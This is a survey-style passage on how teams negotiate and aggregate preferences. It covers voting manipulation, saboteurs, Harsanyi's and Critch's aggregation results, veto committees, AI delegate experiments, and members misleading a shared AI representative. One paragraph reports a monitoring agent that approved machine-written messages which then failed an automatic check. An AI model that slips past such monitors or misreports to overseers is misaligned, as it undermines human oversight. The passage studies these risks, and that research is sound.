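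Members can manipulate Borda voting by changing their rankings. Suppose Anna ranks three proposals A, B, C, while Boris and Clara both rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B beats A by 5 to 4. If Anna moves B to last place, A and B tie with 4 points each. In *Strategic Voting in the Context of Stable-Matching of Teams* (2022), Schmerler, Hazon and Kraus study such manipulation in teams that use Borda voting to rank possible partners, as when a team of students ranks professors for a project. They prove that one member can efficiently calculate how to manipulate the vote. The problem is computationally hard for a coalition, though an approximate solution is possible.

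### Infiltrators and saboteurs

The other side might try to place its own agents on the team. Suppose two real buyers ask for prices of 10 and 20, while three agents working for the seller ask for 85, 90 and 100. The mediator chooses 10, and either real buyer can veto a bad offer from the seller. Under majority voting, the seller's three agents could accept any offer.

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues therefore describe the mediator as robust against infiltration by the counterpart. Their argument covers an infiltrator's votes and demands, but not leaks. Every member knows the team's deadline and how quickly it plans to concede, so a single infiltrator could tell the seller how long to wait.

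A rival buyer who wants the deal to fail is more dangerous, because one veto is enough to block it. The researchers simulated saboteurs who behaved like members with very high reservation values. They also tested versions in which only three-quarters or half of the team's members had to accept an incoming offer. The table gives average scores with long deadlines.

| Chance that a team has a saboteur | Unanimity | Three-quarters | Half |
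|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

Unanimity does best when every member is trustworthy, but the three-quarters rule is already better when a quarter of teams have a saboteur. Unlike unanimity, the three-quarters rule lets the team accept an offer that leaves an honest member below its reservation value.

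### Protocols for language-model agents

More recent teams of language-model agents use different protocols. In *MIND* (2026), agents plan a group trip item by item. For each item, one agent proposes a value and the others vote, and a two-to-one split on the final attempt counts as a failure. In one example, two agents want moderately priced restaurants, a third insists on cheap ones, and they fail to agree. Agents also estimate how firmly the others hold their views, and may give way if their own preference seems weaker. This resembles giving up unimportant issues to a mediator, but it relies on guesses about teammates. These agents negotiate with one another, not with a hotel or restaurant.

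*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* tests whether written rules help a team of sales agents win a meeting with a simulated executive who remembers earlier messages. The rules tell the agents, for example, to open with a question about the customer's workload and never to offer a discount. The team won a meeting in three of ten runs with the rules and a director agent, and in none of five runs without them. If the rules and director made no difference, all three successes would still fall among those ten runs about a quarter of the time by chance.

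In a harder version, the executive demanded that the team sign a confidentiality agreement through a link, which the team's rules forbade. In five runs, the agents politely refused and never got the meeting. In five others, ordinary code detected the deadlock, erased the agents' record of the conversation and sent a prewritten message, and the team got the meeting every time. The researchers had written this message to meet the executive's fixed test for granting a meeting, so the result does not show that a team could find such a solution itself. When a language model wrote the message instead, all five attempts failed an automatic check, although a monitoring agent had approved four of them.

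The three sales agents have different jobs but represent the same company, so their protocol does not need to protect members with conflicting interests. A team representing several people could combine language models with the unanimity mediator. Each agent would work out what its owner needs, and ordinary code would choose the most demanding answer on each issue. The code could also do calculations that the agents might neglect, such as counting how many groups gain from each plan, which helped Ali's proposers.

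The mediator's guarantee would then depend on how accurately each agent answered. If Clara's agent mistakenly reported that a price of €65 was low enough, the team would offer €65, and Clara would get about 42 points instead of the 50 she wanted.

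## Replacing the team with one agent that represents everyone

A side could avoid voting by giving one AI agent everyone's instructions and letting it negotiate. Unlike the representative in the Valencia simulations, which knew only its own preferences, this agent would know what every member wants. If it ranks all packages by a single score, a counterpart cannot lead it around a cycle, and it will not bid against itself. But someone has to choose how to calculate the score, and members who disagree about the deal may also disagree about the calculation.

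### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi, who later described the joint-bargaining paradox, proved in 1955 that, under certain conditions, the score must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is the value of package x to member i and wᵢ is that member's weight. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives a short formal version. The theorem has three conditions:

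- Every member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.
- The representative also ranks prospects by expected utility.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for every member, the representative ranks it at least as high.

Expected utility requires *independence*, which means that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better (*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*). Harsanyi's theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility result because members' choices between gambles show how strongly they care about each package, not just how they rank it.

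Suppose Anna and Boris must choose between a lopsided package worth 10 to Anna and 1 to Boris and an even package worth 5 to each. All values are gains over having no deal. If Anna and Boris are weighted equally, a representative that adds their gains chooses the lopsided package, by 11 to 10. A representative that multiplies their gains, as the Nash bargaining solution does, chooses the even package, by 25 to 10.

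To see why Harsanyi's conditions favour adding, suppose there is also a package worth (1, 10). A coin toss between the two lopsided packages gives each owner 5.5 on average, so both owners prefer it to the even package, and the representative must too. If the representative ranked the even package above both lopsided ones, independence would require it to rank the even package above the coin toss, which contradicts that preference. It must therefore rank at least one lopsided package above the even one.

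A representative that multiplies expected gains breaks independence here. It prefers the coin toss to the even package, by 30.25 to 25, but once the coin has landed, it prefers the even package to whichever lopsided package came up. The owners may still think the coin toss is fairer than either lopsided package, because it gives both of them a chance. If so, they have a reason to reject independence for group decisions, even if each accepts it for their own.

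### Choosing the weights

The theorem does not determine the weights. If Anna's weight is below four ninths and Boris has the rest, the weighted sum favours the even package. Equal weights have no fixed meaning, because utilities have no natural unit. If we multiply all of Boris's values by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the packages become (10, 10) and (5, 50). The equally weighted sum now favours the even package, which has become (5, 50), while the product favours it on either scale. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which applies the theorem to a single AI acting for everyone, therefore fixes a particular scale for each person before adding.

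The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that these utilities describe choices between gambles and need not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The dispute matters less to a negotiating side, because its members can agree on weights without claiming that the result measures anyone's well-being.

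A weighted sum can also leave a member worse off than no deal. With equal weights, a package worth (12, −1) beats the even package by 11 to 10, although Boris would rather walk away. The Nash product rules this out because it applies only to packages that leave nobody below their fallback. A representative that adds gains needs a separate rule to exclude packages that do.

A real agent will not satisfy Harsanyi's conditions exactly, but small departures change the result only slightly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that when violations of the unanimity condition are bounded, the representative's score differs from some weighted sum by at most half the largest violation allowed.

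### When members hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose a buyer will turn the cottage into a hotel if the council permits it and will keep it as a house otherwise. Anna wants a hotel and thinks permission is 80 per cent likely. Boris wants a house and thinks permission is 20 per cent likely. Each values the outcome they want at 10 and the other at 0, so both expect 8 from this buyer. Another buyer offers a compromise certain to be worth 6 to each, so both owners prefer the first buyer.

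A representative that gives the owners equal weight will choose the compromise, which gives them a total of 12. The hotel plan gives them a total of 10 whatever the council decides, because one owner gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Changing the weights does not alter the choice if the representative averages the owners' beliefs and puts the chance of permission at 50 per cent, because each owner's expected gain from the hotel plan is then 5. If the representative adopts Anna's belief, it will choose the hotel plan, which both owners prefer, only if it also gives her more than two thirds of the weight.

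In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) prove that this problem is general. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also require the group to adopt any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. The only procedures that meet these requirements take the group's beliefs from a single member.

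The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin thought the mistake was to insist on following every unanimous preference. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, modern one. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they dislike. The others love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change very little. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because the people's reasons contradict each other, but also no reason to refuse.

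In *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) offer a test that a representative could apply. A unanimous preference counts only if one set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The hotel plan fails because Anna prefers it to the compromise only if permission is more than 60 per cent likely, and Boris only if it is less than 40 per cent likely. A trade based on different tastes, such as letting the owner who cares about the furniture keep it, can pass. Gilboa and colleagues reason that tastes cannot be wrong, but when beliefs are incompatible, someone may be mistaken.

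Such a test is hard to apply consistently to many trades. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator that never objects to trades between people with identical beliefs, or to a set of unrelated trades of this kind. If the regulator accepts two unrelated trades together, it must accept each separately. The only policy that satisfies these conditions is to allow every trade, including bets.

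Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, offers another solution, which weakens the requirement that the group share its members' unanimous preferences. The group adds its members' values but combines their beliefs geometrically, which with equal weights means taking the geometric mean of their odds. If Anna thinks an event is 90 per cent likely and Boris thinks it is 50 per cent likely, their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the group's are 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. A simple average would give 70 per cent. Geometric combination gives the group the same belief whether its members take in new evidence before or after combining their views. In the hotel example, equal weights give a 50 per cent probability of permission, so the representative still chooses the compromise.

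### Disagreement that comes from private information

The representative should first find out whether members disagree because they know different things. Mongin gives an example in which the representative should reject a belief that every member holds. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Anna and Boris each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. The representative then asks each of them how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls, counting zero as even.

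Suppose both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each puts the chance of an even number at 10 per cent. Averaging their answers would also give 10 per cent, but the representative can work out from them that both drew white, so the number is certainly two and therefore even. In the same way, one agent that hears from every owner can combine their news about the cottage without the risk that someone forgets to mention theirs in a meeting.

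### Giving more weight to whoever predicts better

People may still disagree after sharing everything they know. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how an agent should act for two people, its *principals*, who know each other's beliefs but don't want to change their own. Critch looks for *Pareto optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, as each judges it in advance.

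Critch proves that such an agent must evaluate each principal's interests using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that the principal had given to what the agent has since observed. If Alice starts with weight w₁ and gave the observations probability P₁, and Bob starts with w₂ and gave them P₂, Alice's share of the weight becomes

w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂).

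Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice thinks an event is 90 per cent likely while Bob thinks it is 10 per cent likely. If it happens, multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave it yields 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. If it does not happen, the weights are reversed. When the principals agree on the probability of every observation, the weights never change, and Critch's rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

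In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. The robot's rule is to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this rule, compared with 20 from an even split.

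No fixed weights can achieve this. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above two thirds, Alice always gets all of it, and below one third, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to the favoured principal, but the other principal never expects more than 20.

### Whether principals would accept shifting weights

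Alice and Bob would both choose this rule before seeing the cake, but they would be betting against each other, and at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. Whatever the true probability, the bet gives them a total of 30, while an even split gives them 40. If red and green are equally likely, each averages 15 from the bet. The bet also fails the test of Gilboa and colleagues, because no single probability would lead both to prefer it to an even split. Alice prefers it only if red is more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if red is less than one third likely.

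The weights can also become extreme quickly. If three events happen, and Alice gave each a 90 per cent chance while Bob gave each 10 per cent, her weight becomes 729 times his. Smaller disagreements add up too. If ten events all happen, and Alice gave each a 60 per cent chance while Bob gave each 50 per cent, her weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. The agent then mostly serves Alice in all later decisions, including those unrelated to her predictions.

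The principals could set a minimum weight of, say, 0.4 each. In the cake example, the robot would then always split the cake, and both would give up the advantage they expected from the bet. That may be sensible for people who doubt their own forecasts, although Critch's principals have no such doubts.

A principal who loses a bet also has a reason to break the agreement. Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They leave the case in which principals keep some control over the agent to future work. Most co-owners keep some control, so shifting weights suits a side only if its members can commit to the contract or the bets are too small to justify breaking it.

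### Keeping the members' vetoes

A side can avoid choosing weights if its agent makes a change only when no member objects. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) illustrates this with a committee that must agree unanimously to any change in its pizza order. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. Starting from a plain cheese pizza, they will add either topping and then the other, but they will not swap one topping for the other.

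The committee has *incomplete preferences*, because it ranks neither topping above the other and keeps whichever it has. An indifferent committee, by contrast, would be willing to swap. Every trade must leave each member at least as well off, so nobody can lead the committee through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, as the cottage buyer did with the majority cycle. Wentworth also argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options.

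However, the result depends on where the committee starts. If Anna and Boris have no deal, they will accept whichever of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10) the counterpart offers first, and will then refuse to switch to either of the others. A counterpart who makes the first offer can therefore choose any package that both owners prefer to no deal.

The committee can also miss gains that require two steps. Soares, in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, describes two trades offered to Alice and Bob. In one, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Each trade hurts someone, so a committee whose members each have a veto refuses both. If Alice and Bob accepted both, Alice would have two more peppers and could give one to Bob, leaving each a pepper better off.

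Soares argues that capable members would find a way to make such side deals, or agree in advance to trades that help them on average. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. Both should agree beforehand to accept either result. In the dialogue, Wentworth replies that many real systems, such as markets, do not coordinate this well. Wentworth and David Lorell returned to the subject in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

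Side deals bring back the problem of choosing weights, because the members must decide how to divide what they gain. Soares accepts that the members cannot settle this from their utility functions alone and also need some idea of what is fair.

A group can also choose a rule between fixed weights and full vetoes. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends Harsanyi's theorem to groups that use a set of weightings. The agent could then make a change only if the result is better under every weighting in the set. Suppose the draft is the even package and the owners agree that Anna's weight should be between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent would keep the draft, because the lopsided package is better only if her weight is above 0.44. If they narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, it would switch. A wider range gives members more protection but lets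 the agent accept fewer trades.

Keeping vetoes also protects the members from the joint-bargaining paradox.

### Evidence from AI delegates

*Choose Your Agent* reports the closest large experiment on people who let AI negotiate for them. 243 people in 81 groups of three traded coloured chips whose values differed from person to person. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser recommended a move the player could change, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate made the player's moves without asking. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could ignore the help on any turn.

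The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest possible gain. In an earlier study, groups without AI averaged 0.537.

| Help available | Change in group gain | p-value | p-value, corrected for three comparisons | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 19% |

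The other 21 per cent of players preferred no AI help. The delegate's effect on group welfare is promising but uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after the correction and the comparison groups came from a different study.

The researchers attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players who asked the adviser for an offer changed it 29 per cent of the time, more often to shrink the trade than to enlarge it. Only about 30 per cent of players changed their offers after hearing from the coach. The model also took more than ten seconds of each one-minute turn to answer, which left players less time to consider its advice.

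The filter does not fully explain the results. Players used the delegate for only about half of their offers, and the offers they made themselves in those games also produced unusually large gains. In simulations where AI agents made every move, groups averaged 0.595, no better than the average of about 0.62 for groups with access to delegates. If human interference were the main problem, removing people entirely should have helped more than giving them delegates.

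The experiment suggests that members may resist giving up control even when doing so might help them. However, each delegate served one person, so the experiment did not test a representative that must balance several people's interests. The researchers propose a *veto window*, in which the agent's decision takes effect unless its user objects within a set time. A shared representative could give every owner such a window. This would preserve unanimity without letting an unanswered message block a deal, but an owner who missed the message would lose the chance to object.

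### Members who mislead their representative

A single representative depends on what members tell it, and each scoring rule gives them a different reason to lie. If the representative adds up the members' gains, Boris can claim that the even package is worth 7 to him instead of 5, which raises that package's total to 12 and puts it ahead of the lopsided package's 11.

The representative could prevent simple exaggeration by counting each member's favourite package as 1. The lopsided package would then be worth 1 to Anna and 0.2 to Boris, and the even package 0.5 to Anna and 1 to Boris. The even package would win by 1.5 to 1.2, but Anna could make the lopsided one win by claiming that the even package is worth only 0.1 to her.

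Exaggerating every value by the same factor doesn't change which package has the largest product of gains, but lying about a fallback can. If Anna falsely claims she could get 4 without a deal, her gains appear to be 6 from the lopsided package and 1 from the even one. The products become 6 and 5, so the representative switches to the lopsided package. Critch lists this kind of exaggeration and dishonest reports of beliefs among the problems a practical system would have to solve.

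In Critch's cake example, Alice can gain by misreporting her belief. Suppose she says red is 50 per cent likely when she thinks it is 90 per cent likely, and Bob reports honestly. If the cake looks red, her weight becomes 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, so she gets all of it. If it looks green, her weight falls only to 0.5/1.4, or about 0.36, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, she now expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

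A member who claims to have a good fallback can show a written offer from another buyer, but nobody can check how much Boris would miss the furniture. The representative could rely more on claims that members can prove. It could also ask members to pay for what they say they want, for example by giving up some of the sale price to keep the furniture.

### Checking and revoking the mandate

Members can limit what their representative may agree to instead of supervising every decision. Thereze and Vaidya (2025), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a principal who must deal with another party through a delegate that knows more than she does. She cannot take part in the talks, but she can restrict which sets of contracts the delegate may offer. They show that such restrictions can achieve any outcome she could get by asking the other party directly for its private information, provided that the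 other party would do best by answering honestly, whatever the delegate knows, and would never end up worse off than by refusing. For instance, a government whose purchasing agency is too willing to spend should let it choose from a limited range of contracts.

This model has one principal, so co-owners would first have to agree on the limits. If Anna, Boris and Clara each insist on their own minimum price, the agent cannot sell for less than 100 unless they also let it compensate Clara out of the proceeds.

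Ordinary code can check a proposed deal against limits such as a minimum price or a required disclosure about the roof. It could also recalculate the score from the members' reported values, the agreed weights and the packages the agent considered. An auditor could do this while keeping each member's answers private, since seeing one another's answers would make it easier for members to tailor their lies. Neither check would reveal that the agent had overlooked a better package, so members might also let a separate agent search for one before they sign.

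The right to revoke the mandate is a harder problem. If any owner can withdraw at any time for any reason, each has a veto, and the counterpart may not trust an agreement with their agent. Agreements between members also become less reliable. If Bob can dismiss the robot when he sees a red cake and knows he has lost the bet, Alice has no reason to accept it.

If the owners can withdraw only when the agent breaks its instructions, they can stop a faulty agent but not escape a fair decision that went against them. They would need a short delay between agreement and signature so that someone other than the agent could decide whether it had broken its instructions. The right to withdraw for other reasons could end when the agent begins making binding offers. An owner who later lost their job and needed to keep the cottage, for example, would have to ask the others for permission to withdraw.
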